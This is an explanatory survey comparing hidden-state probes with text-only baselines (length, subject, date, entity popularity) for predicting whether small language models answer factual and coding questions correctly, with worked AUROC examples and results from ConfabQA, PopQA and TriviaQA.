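# Text-only baselines for predicting language model errors from the question alone

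## Predicting errors from outside the model

Correctness prediction is the task of estimating, before a language model answers a question, whether the answer will be right. An operator who expects a small model to fail on a question can send it to a larger one, fetch documents for the model to consult, or decline to answer. The task also bears on a theoretical dispute about whether language models carry information about the limits of their own knowledge. Some predictors use numbers that the model computes while it processes the question. Others use only features of the question, such as its length, its subject or the fame of the person it concerns, and do not need the model once they are trained.

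Predicting errors from outside the model takes little compute, and it also provides a check on predictions made from the model's internals. If the question alone is enough to predict most of a model's errors, then accurate predictions from the internals are weak evidence that the model has special information about itself.

### From a question to a grade

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, set up the task in an especially simple form. They give a question to a language model, the target model, and save its internal numbers at the question's last token (a word or piece of a word), before the model generates any text. They then let the model answer at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token. They compare the answer with a reference answer and record a correctness label, 1 for right or 0 for wrong. A predictor learns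 from some of the questions and their labels, and is tested on how well it predicts the labels of questions left out of its training.

Researchers have to decide how to label a question as one the model gets right or wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions because a model can get those right by luck. At temperatures above zero, a model may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, and no predictor can foresee which attempt will be right. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, therefore sampled up to 50 answers per question and also tried to predict the share that were right.

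Grading introduces its own errors. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, graded a chatbot by checking whether an accepted answer appeared anywhere in its reply. Measured against human graders, this check had a precision of 0.85, so about one in seven of the replies it passed were wrong. Grading errors can also favor some predictors over others. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examines labels based on keyword overlap, in a setting where the model has already written its conclusion. These labels depend partly on surface features of the text, so anything that tracks those features appears to predict correctness. When two independent AI judges replaced the keyword rule, the share of strictly correct answers fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, and different predictors performed best.

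### Hidden states and probes

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examines small models including Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and 2,048 entries in each vector. Counting the input to the first layer, that gives 29 vectors per token.

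The prefill state is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. Each hidden state can depend only on its own token and the ones before it, so the last is the only one in the prompt that can reflect the whole prompt. The model also computes the first token of its answer from this state. If a model's hidden states contain information about whether it can answer correctly, the prefill state is an obvious place to look.

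A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict a label, here the correctness label, while the target model itself stays fixed. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use about the simplest one possible. They average the hidden states of the questions that the model got right, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and of those it got wrong, $\mu_{\text{false}}$, and take the difference $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$. With $\mu$ as the midpoint of the two averages, a new question with hidden state $h$ gets the score

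$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

A high score means that the hidden state lies towards those of the questions the model got right. Kazei's slightly more elaborate probe compresses each hidden state to 16 numbers and fits a logistic regression to them. If either method works, the hidden states differ between the questions the model got right and those it got wrong. As Kazei points out, this doesn't show whether the model uses the difference.

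### Keeping score

The chatbot that Mielke and colleagues studied correctly answered only 4.8% of its test questions, which came from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection used throughout this field. A predictor that ignored the question and always guessed "wrong" would have been accurate 95.2% of the time. The accuracy obtained by always predicting the more common label is called the majority baseline, and a predictor's accuracy means little unless it is compared with this baseline.

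Many studies instead report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for error predictors, note that these two values are the same whatever the share of right answers, which makes it possible to compare results for strong and weak target models. However, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a predictor can have a high AUROC even when its stated probabilities are badly off.

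### What an outsider may use

A text-only baseline predicts the correctness label from the question or facts about it, without using anything the target model computes when given that question. It may use the question's wording, length and format, as well as public facts such as how many people view the Wikipedia page of the person in the question. Kazei lets one baseline use the annotator's category for how hard each question should be. A baseline may also use the target model's grades on other questions, which it needs in order to learn, for example, that this model is good at geography and bad at film.

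A predictor that works from outside the model cannot use its hidden states, output probabilities or answer. *Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) requires every feature to be available without running the original model. The benchmark by Pacchiardi and colleagues bars the model's outputs but allows its internal activations, although the baselines they supply use neither.

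Some common comparisons rely on the target model, so they don't count as outside predictors. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical questions, compares its probe with three signals from the target model: the uncertainty in its next-word probabilities, the agreement between its repeated answers, and the probability it assigns to "Yes" when asked to judge correctness. These comparisons can show that a probe adds information beyond the model's output, but not how well a predictor could do from the question alone. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is under a given model, is also an inside signal when the target model computes it, even though it may look like a property of the question. A different language model that processes the same question does count as an outside predictor.

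### A probe that has learned only fame

Kazei gives "Who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars?" as a typical hard question. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently names someone else. Anyone could have guessed that a very small model would struggle with a film award from 1968, but no one could tell from the question alone whether this model had stored the answer.

The hidden state must carry a good deal of information about the question for the model to answer it, and it could also carry information about the model itself. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) treats the hidden state as having a public part, available to anyone who processes the question, and a private part specific to the model. The paper calls the private part privileged knowledge when it helps to predict correctness. A probe trained only to predict whether answers are right or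 wrong will use whichever part helps, and its score does not show which one it used.

An invented example shows how well public information alone can predict a model's errors. In it, the target model correctly answers 80% of 500 questions about popular entities and 20% of 500 questions about obscure ones.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | 400 | 100 |
| Obscure | 100 | 400 |

The model answers 500 of the 1,000 questions correctly, so the majority baseline is 50%. A predictor that knows only whether each question is popular or obscure, and predicts "right" for the popular ones and "wrong" for the obscure ones, is 80% accurate.

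The AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one right and one wrong answer, that the flag ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. There are 500 × 500 = 250,000 such pairs. In 400 × 400 = 160,000 of them, the right answer concerns a popular entity and the wrong one an obscure entity, so the flag ranks the pair correctly. In 100 × 100 = 10,000, the reverse is true and the flag ranks the pair incorrectly. The remaining 80,000 pairs are ties, because both questions come from the same half, and they add 40,000 to the total. The AUROC is therefore 200,000 out of 250,000, or 0.80.

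A probe that reaches a respectable AUROC of 0.80 on these questions only matches the popularity flag, so it may have recovered nothing but popularity. One way to check whether it used other information is to score it on the obscure half alone, where the flag is the same for every question and its AUROC is therefore 0.5. A probe that stays well above 0.5 there has detected something besides the flag, though that could still be another public property, such as the question's subject.

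The example also shows that how well the flag predicts errors depends on which questions are chosen. With two equal halves and success rates of $p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ is at least one half, the flag's AUROC is $p$. If the model had answered 60% of one half and 40% of the other correctly, the flag's AUROC would have been 0.60, and popularity alone could not have explained a probe's AUROC of 0.80.

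### Two beginnings in 2022

Mielke and colleagues found in 2020 that one can predict well from the question alone whether a chatbot will answer correctly. Two lines of work that began in 2022 shaped current research on the subject, one using information from inside the model and the other using information from outside it.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic sampled 30 answers from a model to each trivia question, then trained the model to predict the share it got right. They called this prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know". P(IK) is not strictly a probe, because they retrained the whole model along with a new output. That training could have taught the model about the difficulty of trivia as well as drawing out information it already had. When trained only on trivia, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters,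 reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.624 on school mathematics problems.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" considers whether P(IK) might merely capture how hard a question is for anyone, and tests this with two models, A and B, of identical design but different training data. On questions that only A got right, P(IK) averaged 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On questions that only B got right, it averaged 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. Each model's average was higher on the questions it alone got right, as expected if P(IK) captures more than general difficulty, but the gap was small, at about six points.

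In a second test, Kadavath and colleagues trained each model to predict the other's results. B predicted its own results better than A did (0.872 versus 0.846), but the two models predicted A's results equally well (0.863). They called the findings mixed but encouraging, which seems fair.

In another of their results, P(IK) for an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame rose from 18% to 78% when they put the relevant Wikipedia article in the prompt. This result is more striking but is weaker evidence, because an outside observer who could see the article would also have raised the estimate.

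Work on predicting errors from outside the model began with *Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022). Developers test an AI system on thousands of problems and then usually keep only the average result. The paper proposes training a separate model, the assessor, on the individual results. Its title refers to this deliberate use of test data for training, which is normally a serious error in machine learning. The assessor estimates $\hat{R}(r \mid \pi, \mu)$, the probability of result $r$ when a system with profile $\pi$ is given problem $\mu$. The paper recommends that every deployed system come with an assessor.

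Zhou and colleagues then built what they believed were the first assessors for language models. They used a set of 100 decision trees to predict whether a model would correctly tidy data such as dates and email addresses. The inputs were crude yes-or-no features of the text, such as whether a string starts with a digit, along with facts like the size of the model and the number of worked examples in the prompt. For the largest version of GPT-3, the assessor reached an AUROC of 0.917, close to the 0.944 of the model's own confidence. Part of that performance probably came from knowing the number of worked examples, since GPT-3's accuracy on this kind of task rose from 56% with one example to almost 90% with ten.

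Predictors outside the model sometimes do worse. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained assessors to predict the errors of 41 language models on a hard multi-subject exam from several numerical summaries of the question text. Most assessors did little better than chance, and only a few scored near 0.7.

### The comparison that often goes missing

Many later probe studies compared their results only with chance, the majority baseline or the model's stated confidence, and not with a text-only baseline. As late as November 2026, Kazei observed that the probing literature "most often omits" a baseline built from the prompt.

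In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a probe on Llama 2's internal state at the last token of the query to predict whether the model would hallucinate, meaning produce unfaithful or nonsensical content. The probe's accuracy averaged 84% over 15 kinds of task. They compared it with a threshold on perplexity and with asking the model whether it could answer. The model nearly always answered yes, so the second comparison was easy to beat. They did not train a classifier on the words of the query, so it is unknown how much of the 84% such a classifier would have matched.

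There are exceptions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained assessors alongside their probes, and Lugoloobi and colleagues included question length and word frequencies. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) compared its probe with entity popularity.

Results vary widely among studies that compare hidden-state probes with text-only baselines. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe easily beat prompt length on programming tasks. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that features of the question did about as well as hidden states at telling questions apart. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, four simple measures of difficulty, including prompt length and the number of premises, beat every hidden-state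 probe taken before the answer when the test conditions differed from the training conditions.

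## Length, date, subject and difficulty as predictors

The simplest text-only baselines use a few hand-picked numerical features of a question, such as its word count or the year it mentions. They are easy to build, and it is easy to see which facts they rely on. On some question sets, a probe predicts errors only slightly better than these baselines do.

### Turning a question into numbers

Kazei describes each question with eight numeric features: its length in characters, its number of words, whether it mentions a year, which year, how many capitalized words, digits and commas it contains, and whether it ends with a question mark. "Who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars?" has ten words, four of them capitalized, one year, four digits, no commas and a final question mark. Because a subject isn't a number, each possible subject gets its own column. This question has a 1 in the cinema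 column and a 0 in the others.

Logistic regression then combines the features $x_1, \dots, x_k$ into an estimated probability that the target model will be right:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 x_1 + \dots + b_k x_k)}}$$

Training sets the weights $b_0, \dots, b_k$ so that these probabilities fit the correctness labels of the training questions. For example, if the language model tends to fail on long questions, the weight on word count will usually be negative.

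A formula with enough features can fit chance patterns in its training questions, so only its accuracy on other questions counts. Kazei divides the questions into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set once and averages the five accuracies. The probe uses the same five splits and also ends in a logistic regression, so the two methods differ mainly in their inputs.

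### Why these features track errors

A long problem often takes many steps to solve, and a model can make a mistake at each one. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) points out that small error rates compound. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes 10 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time and 50 steps about 60% of the time. In that paper's puzzles, the prompt usually grew with the number of steps, so prompt length can correlate with errors without causing them.

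The link between a question's length and model errors is fairly weak. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) compared the word counts of math problems with how often a group of models failed on them, and found a rank correlation of 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. The length of the reference solution had a slightly stronger correlation, 0.32, but someone predicting errors on a new question has no solution to measure.

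How well length predicts errors also depends on the target model. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained predictors on word count alone and averaged their AUROC over three math datasets. For single answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small general-purpose model, length scored 0.73 and the linear probe 0.68. When the label came from a majority vote over five answers, the probe scored 0.85 and length 0.69. For GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model with adjustable reasoning effort, length's AUROC fell from 0.62 at low effort to 0.46 at high effort, slightly worse than guessing.

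A model can't have learned about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, so it is more likely to answer incorrectly when a question mentions a recent year. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models in Kazei's study, correctly answered 80.7% of the questions about facts from before the cutoff, but only one of the 488 about later facts.

Error rates differ between subjects because training text covers some subjects more fully than others, and because the kinds of question tend to differ too. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 77.1% of Kazei's pre-cutoff history questions but 26.8% of the pre-cutoff cinema questions. Part of this difference may come from how well known the answers are, since some of the history questions are about presidents and chancellors, while some of the cinema questions are about old award winners.

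A benchmark's own difficulty labels can also predict errors. LiveCodeBench labels its programming problems easy, medium or hard. In one of the setups that *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) tested, accuracy fell from 69.3% on easy problems to 47.1% on medium and 37.1% on hard ones. Given the number of problems in each tier, the label alone would have predicted errors in that setup with an AUROC of about 0.64. *Multi-LCB* (2026) found a similar decline in accuracy across 12 programming languages.

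However, the questions that are hard for people are not the same as those that are hard for models. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition math problems with difficulty scores based on students' results. Their linear probes on a model's hidden states could recover the students' difficulty ranking with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but the model's own success rate with only 0.40 to 0.64. The student-based difficulty scores also predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures less well than the probe did.

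*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) replaces the single difficulty label with 19 numbers. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or natural science they require and how long a competent person would need. The 19th number is the chance that a guess would be wrong. A set of decision trees trained on these numbers predicted the results of 15 language models with an average AUROC of 0.84, matching a language model fine-tuned on the full text of the questions. On types of task absent from the training data, the decision trees did slightly better than the fine-tuned model, with an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.79.

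These are high scores for hand-made features, though the mix of questions probably helped. The questions came from 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty, so telling easy benchmarks from hard ones is enough to get many predictions right. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 target models, so for that model the ratings were not strictly outside information. This seems to have made little difference, since the fine-tuned model predicted GPT-4o's errors equally well, with an AUROC of 0.88.

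### Taking length out of the hidden states

Even when a probe beats a length baseline, part of its score may come from length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* compares the two on 444 LiveCodeBench problems. The target model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, passed the tests on 40.1% of its first attempts. A logistic regression on the number of prompt tokens predicted which first attempts passed with an AUROC of 0.657. Three more flexible methods, including a small neural network, did no better using only prompt length, so the limit came from prompt length itself rather than the choice of method. A probe on the prefill state reached 0.881.

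The study then removed length from the hidden states, a procedure called residualization. Each hidden state has 2,560 entries. For each entry $h_j$, the study fitted a straight line that predicts the entry from the prompt length $L$, and kept only the part that the line missed:

$$r_j = h_j - (a_j + b_j L)$$

If an entry tends to be 0.2 higher for every 100 extra tokens, the procedure subtracts 0.6 more from it for a 600-token prompt than for a 300-token prompt. The study fitted the lines to the training problems alone and subtracted the same lines from the test problems. On the training problems, neither the remainders nor any weighted sum of them correlates with length, so a linear probe trained on them cannot use a straight-line relation with length.

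The new probe reached an AUROC of 0.842, averaged over 50 random train-test splits of the problems. Removing length lowered the AUROC by only 0.039, so the original probe captured much more than prompt length.

This is good evidence against length as the explanation, but it rules out little else. A linear fit misses nonlinear relations, such as a hidden-state entry that jumps once a prompt passes a certain length. More importantly, length is a poor stand-in for difficulty. The 444 problems came from all three difficulty tiers, and the study did not include the tier in a baseline or remove it from the hidden states.

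Results from other models on LiveCodeBench suggest that a stronger baseline would have come closer. Lugoloobi and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.64 for length, up to 0.86 for a predictor based on the words in the problem, and 0.91 for their best probe. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* uses hidden states from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning on logic puzzles. The hidden states' contribution to AUROC fell from 0.153 to 0.053 once the baseline included question features such as proof depth.

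### ConfabQA and its four baselines

Kazei's study adds stronger baselines one at a time. Its question set, ConfabQA, separates a question's date from its difficulty. If a test contained only easy questions about old facts and impossible questions about new ones, a probe could predict correctness from the date alone. ConfabQA therefore also includes questions about obscure older facts that were probably in the models' training data but that the models were likely to get wrong.

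The 784 questions cover science, history, culture and cinema. There are 143 about well-known facts from before the cutoff, 153 about obscure facts from before it, and 488 about later facts. Kazei dropped a fifth subject, sports, after Qwen3-1.7B answered none of 26 trial questions correctly. On the final set, the model's accuracy was 62.2% for well-known facts, 33.3% for obscure ones and 19.5% for later ones.

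Kazei ran the same questions through three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen3-1.7B then graded all the answers, including its own, as correct, wrong or a refusal. It marked 235 of its own answers as correct, 402 as wrong and 147 as refusals.

Kazei compared each probe with four baselines. The first uses weighted counts of the words and two-word phrases in the question, and the second uses the eight numeric features described above. The third adds the question's subject to those features, and the fourth adds both the subject and the question's category (well-known, obscure or post-cutoff). The category makes the fourth baseline a more demanding comparison because it reflects the annotator's judgment and doesn't come from the text alone.

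The results for Qwen3-1.7B are below. Scores are percentages of correct predictions, and the margin is the probe's accuracy minus the strongest baseline's.

| What to predict | Questions | Majority | Word counts | Numeric features | Plus subject | Plus category | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 784 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
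| Correct or not, pre-cutoff only | 296 | 52.7 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure only | 153 | 66.7 | 75.2 | 83.0 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Before or after the cutoff | 784 | 62.2 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 95.2 | not used | 98.2 | +3.0 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 549 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, post-cutoff only | 393 | 62.6 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 87.0 | +9.6 |

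Across all questions, the probe beats the majority baseline by 12.4 points. Its lead is 5.7 points over word counts, 5.1 over the numeric features, 4.5 when those features include the subject, and 2.4 when they include the category. The 2.4-point lead is small, since the probe's accuracy typically varied by 3.1 points from one part of the data to another.

The effect is larger for the pre-cutoff questions, where the probe beats the majority baseline by 32.1 points but beats a baseline that uses only word counts by about 5. Most of the 32.1-point lead therefore need not come from information the model has about its own knowledge. Subject explains a good deal of the word-count baseline's success, while the cutoff can't, since all these questions fall before it. Qwen3-1.7B got most of the history and culture questions right and most of the science and cinema questions wrong. A rule that predicts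 this from the subject alone would be 70.9% accurate, compared with 52.7% for the majority baseline.

On the obscure questions, the probe beats word counts by 5.3 points but loses to the numeric features by 2.5, so the choice of baseline could easily decide the conclusion. The 2.5-point gap is only about four of the 153 questions, too few to show that the hidden state is worse than the text. Adding the subject here lowered the baseline's accuracy from 83.0% to 81.1%, as extra features can when there are few questions to learn from.

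The text was also nearly enough to predict whether a question concerned events after the cutoff, mostly because nearly every such question names a year. Text features were 94.0% to 95.2% accurate on this task and the probe was 98.2% accurate, so most of the probe's accuracy requires no access to the model. Kazei left out the category here because it gives away the answer.

The comparison slightly favors the probe, because Kazei compared the best of 29 layers with the best of only four baselines, which gave the probe more chances to do well by luck. To measure this advantage, Kazei shuffled the labels so that there was nothing real to find. The best layer still led by 0.6 points on average, and 5% of the leads exceeded 1.3 points. A margin of about 1 point is therefore not evidence that the probe is better than the baselines.

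Kazei also repeated the main comparison on 30 random subsets with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Across all questions, Qwen3-1.7B's margin averaged 4.3 points and was positive in every subset. For the pre-cutoff and the obscure questions, it averaged about 1 point and was negative in some subsets. The probe may have found a little beyond the text.

For the other two models, the probe's lead over the strongest of the four baselines in predicting correctness on all questions was similarly small, at 1.7 points for Gemma and 2.4 for Llama. Even the strongest baseline can be too weak. Llama got most of the pre-cutoff questions right and almost all the later ones wrong, so a rule that predicts "right" before the cutoff and "wrong" after it would be 92.6% accurate. Kazei's strongest baseline reached 91.8% and the probe 94.3%, so the probe's lead over the date rule is 1.7 points.

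### Why a refusal should be easier to detect

The probe did better at predicting whether a model that failed to answer correctly would refuse or give a wrong answer, beating the strongest baseline by 7.4 points for Qwen, 16.3 for Gemma and 2.2 for Llama. There was little room for a larger margin on Llama because it refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly, so always predicting a refusal was already 91.9% accurate.

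Kazei argues that this is to be expected. The last hidden state before the answer is part of the computation that determines whether the model refuses, so it must contain information about that decision. Whether an answer is correct depends on whether it matches the facts, and the model can produce the answer without representing anywhere whether it does.

The refusals support the first half of the argument. Qwen3-1.7B nearly always begins a refusal with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and Kazei found that the ten next words most favored by the probe's refusal direction were all versions of "as". The probe seems to have detected the first word of the coming answer rather than the model's recognition of what it doesn't know.

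Kazei tested this by changing the hidden state directly. On 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, a strong push in the refusal direction made 97% of the answers open like a refusal, but only 30% ended up as refusals. Forcing the answer to start with "As", without changing the hidden state, led to refusals 37% of the time. A push in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers, so the model had not been refusing questions it could otherwise answer correctly. Pushes along the direction that separates correct from incorrect answers had no consistent effect.

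The second half of the argument is weaker because it shows only that a model need not represent whether it will be correct. A model could still use an internal estimate of its chance of being right to decide whether to refuse, and a probe could then find that estimate.

The contrast between refusals and correctness also depends on how the answers are graded. Kazei had a second AI system, which could search the web, grade Qwen's 784 answers. Its grades matched the original ones 87% of the time but were stricter, with 467 answers marked wrong, up from 402. Under the new grades, the probe's lead over word counts fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points for refusals and rose from 6.0 to 9.8 points for correctness.

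Both leads stayed positive, as Kazei notes, but their order reversed. The check used only word counts as a baseline, so the lead for correctness might have been smaller against the stronger baselines. Even so, the claim that refusals are much easier to detect than errors is less secure than the main results suggest. Some of the reference answers are also doubtful, because an automated check of the 400 that nobody had verified flagged 22 as wrong or based on a false premise and 43 as ambiguous.

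### Llama's larger margins

The strongest evidence that the probes pick up information about correctness comes from two other datasets. Kazei ran the models on samples from TriviaQA and from PopQA, whose questions are built from Wikidata facts about entities of widely varying fame. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, Llama's probe beat the strongest text baseline by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA. For Qwen3-1.7B, the margins were 4.4 and 9.6 points.

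Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference. Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B, yet its margin on PopQA was only 5.8 points. Refusals were a more serious possibility. Llama refused 62.9% of the PopQA questions and Qwen3-1.7B only 1.7%, and a refusal counts as an incorrect answer. Llama's probe might therefore have been detecting refusals. Kazei removed them and trained the probes and baselines again, with these results:

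| Dataset | Model | Strongest baseline | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 79.2% | +3.3 |
| PopQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 61.6% | 82.4% | +20.8 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 69.4% | +9.4 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 56.5% | 74.2% | +17.7 |

About 83% of Llama's margin remained, so most of it came from telling right answers from wrong ones.

Kazei concludes that Llama's hidden states contain much richer information about correctness than Qwen's, but the table supports this less clearly than the probes' margins over the baselines suggest. On PopQA, the two models' probes are only 3.2 points apart, while their baselines are 14.3 points apart. Most of the difference in margins there comes from Llama's weaker baseline, although Kazei argues that the baseline does not explain it. On TriviaQA, the probes account for more of the difference than the baselines do.

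Llama's large margin on PopQA may be genuine, because its errors may be harder to predict from the text. But Llama's baseline also had less data to learn from. Removing refusals left 102 correct and 102 incorrect answers for Llama, compared with 355 of each for Qwen. A predictor based on word counts does much worse with few examples, because most words appear in only a few questions. None of the four baselines, as Kazei describes them, includes the entity's popularity, even though the PopQA sample was spread evenly over five levels of popularity.

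Kazei suggests that training explains the difference between the models. Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. An internal estimate of its own accuracy would help a model learn to do this. The explanation is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, and all four have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A cleaner test would train the same model with and without this stage.

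Kazei also tested whether a probe trained on one dataset works on another without retraining. Llama's probe beat the majority baseline by an average of 18.9 points on the dataset it was trained on and 15.2 points on the others, keeping about 81% of its lead. This makes it less likely that the probe had learned only patterns specific to one question set. For Gemma and Qwen, the probes did worse on average than the baseline on the other datasets.

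However, the 81% applies to the lead over the majority baseline, not to the 21 to 25 point margins over text baselines. Refusals may also account for much of it, since they made up roughly three quarters of Llama's incorrect results on PopQA and about 92% on ConfabQA. A probe that had learned to detect refusals on PopQA could therefore do well on ConfabQA. The probe trained on PopQA was 94.0% accurate on ConfabQA, only slightly better than the date-only rule, at 92.6%.

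## How well the popularity of an entity predicts errors

Kazei's baselines left out popularity, which is a serious gap on PopQA. The dataset's questions about film directors all use the same wording, so only the film's name distinguishes an easy question from a hard one, and anyone can check on Wikipedia whether the film is famous.

### Measuring popularity

Language models tend to retain a fact better when their training text repeats it often. The most direct measure of an entity's popularity would be how often it appears in that text. But many developers keep their training text private, and finding every mention of an entity in billions of words takes a lot of computing. Most researchers instead use public stand-ins, such as the number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page, the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it (its sitelinks), and the number of statements about it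 in Wikidata, the database of facts linked to Wikipedia.

Across 35,868 entities, *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.335 between page views and mentions in a sample of Wikipedia text. Page views correlate more strongly with how familiar a name is to a model. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.70, with a range of 0.51 to 0.85, between page views and the probability that 22 language models assign to each entity's name. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), page views also predicted models' factual knowledge better than sitelinks did, and the correlation for sitelinks was 0.502. The paper's explanation is that page views follow English-language interest and so better reflect the training text.

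Some researchers refine the measure further. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes page views from after the model's training period, because an entity such as Greenland can become much more famous later. *KGHaluBench* (2026) uses learned weights to combine seven statistics, including page views and Wikipedia article length, into one score. A probe that outperforms raw page views may not outperform these refined measures.

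### PopQA and the first correlations

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built PopQA to test how well the question alone predicts whether a model remembers a fact. They sampled facts from Wikidata, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as a film, "director" and a person. They turned these facts into about 14,000 questions about the subjects, using a fixed template for each of 16 relations. Earlier researchers had often counted how many times the answer appears in training text. Mallen and colleagues used only the subject and the relation, because both are visible in the question.

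One study tested ten models and correlated the logarithm of monthly page views for the question's subject with whether each answer was right. The correlation was about 0.4 for the strongest model, GPT-3 davinci-003, and about 0.1 for the small GPT-Neo 1.3B.

A rough conversion makes these values comparable with AUROC. Suppose that log page views follow two bell curves of equal width, one for the questions the model gets right and one for those it gets wrong. If the model gets a share $p$ of the questions right and the correlation is $r$, then

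$$d = \frac{r}{\sqrt{p(1-p)(1-r^2)}}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the centers of the curves in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, so a correlation of 0.4 gives a $d$ of about 0.92 and an AUROC of about 0.74. That is a good score for a single number that anyone can look up, though it leaves many errors unpredicted.

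How well popularity predicts errors also depends on the relation the question asks about. On questions asking for a director or author, the larger models had fairly low accuracy, which rose with the subject's popularity. On questions asking for a country, their accuracy was high and hardly depended on popularity. Mallen and colleagues suggest that models can often guess a country from the subject's name, and that for relations with few possible answers they tend to give the most common one, such as red for a color. Such guesses succeed about as often for obscure subjects as for famous ones. A fair popularity baseline should therefore include the relation, which can be read from the question.

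Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on popular subjects, those with more than about 10,000 page views a month. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters was 15% accurate, one with 20 billion was 16%, and GPT-3 davinci-003 was 19%. This helps explain why popularity predicts the errors of larger models better. A small model also fails on many popular subjects, so popularity does little to predict whether it will succeed.

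Mallen and colleagues also used popularity to decide when to fetch a Wikipedia passage. Fetching one only when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold raised accuracy on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

### Newer models

The models in that study are now several generations old. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) tested newer ones differently, by naming an entity and asking the model to list every fact it could about that entity. They measured recall, the share of facts from Wikipedia and other web pages that the model's output covered, and precision, the share of the model's statements that those sources supported. To study popularity, they drew 200 entities from each of three tiers, defined by the number of Wikidata statements about the entity.

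| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 0.242 | 0.285 | 0.387 |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.757 | 0.745 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.362 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.512 | 0.510 | 0.630 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 0.075 | 0.059 | 0.081 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.542 |

GPT-5.4's recall rises by 14.5 points from the least to the most popular tier, while Llama 4 Scout's barely changes. As with GPT-Neo 1.3B, popularity predicts little about a model that states few facts even about well-known entities.

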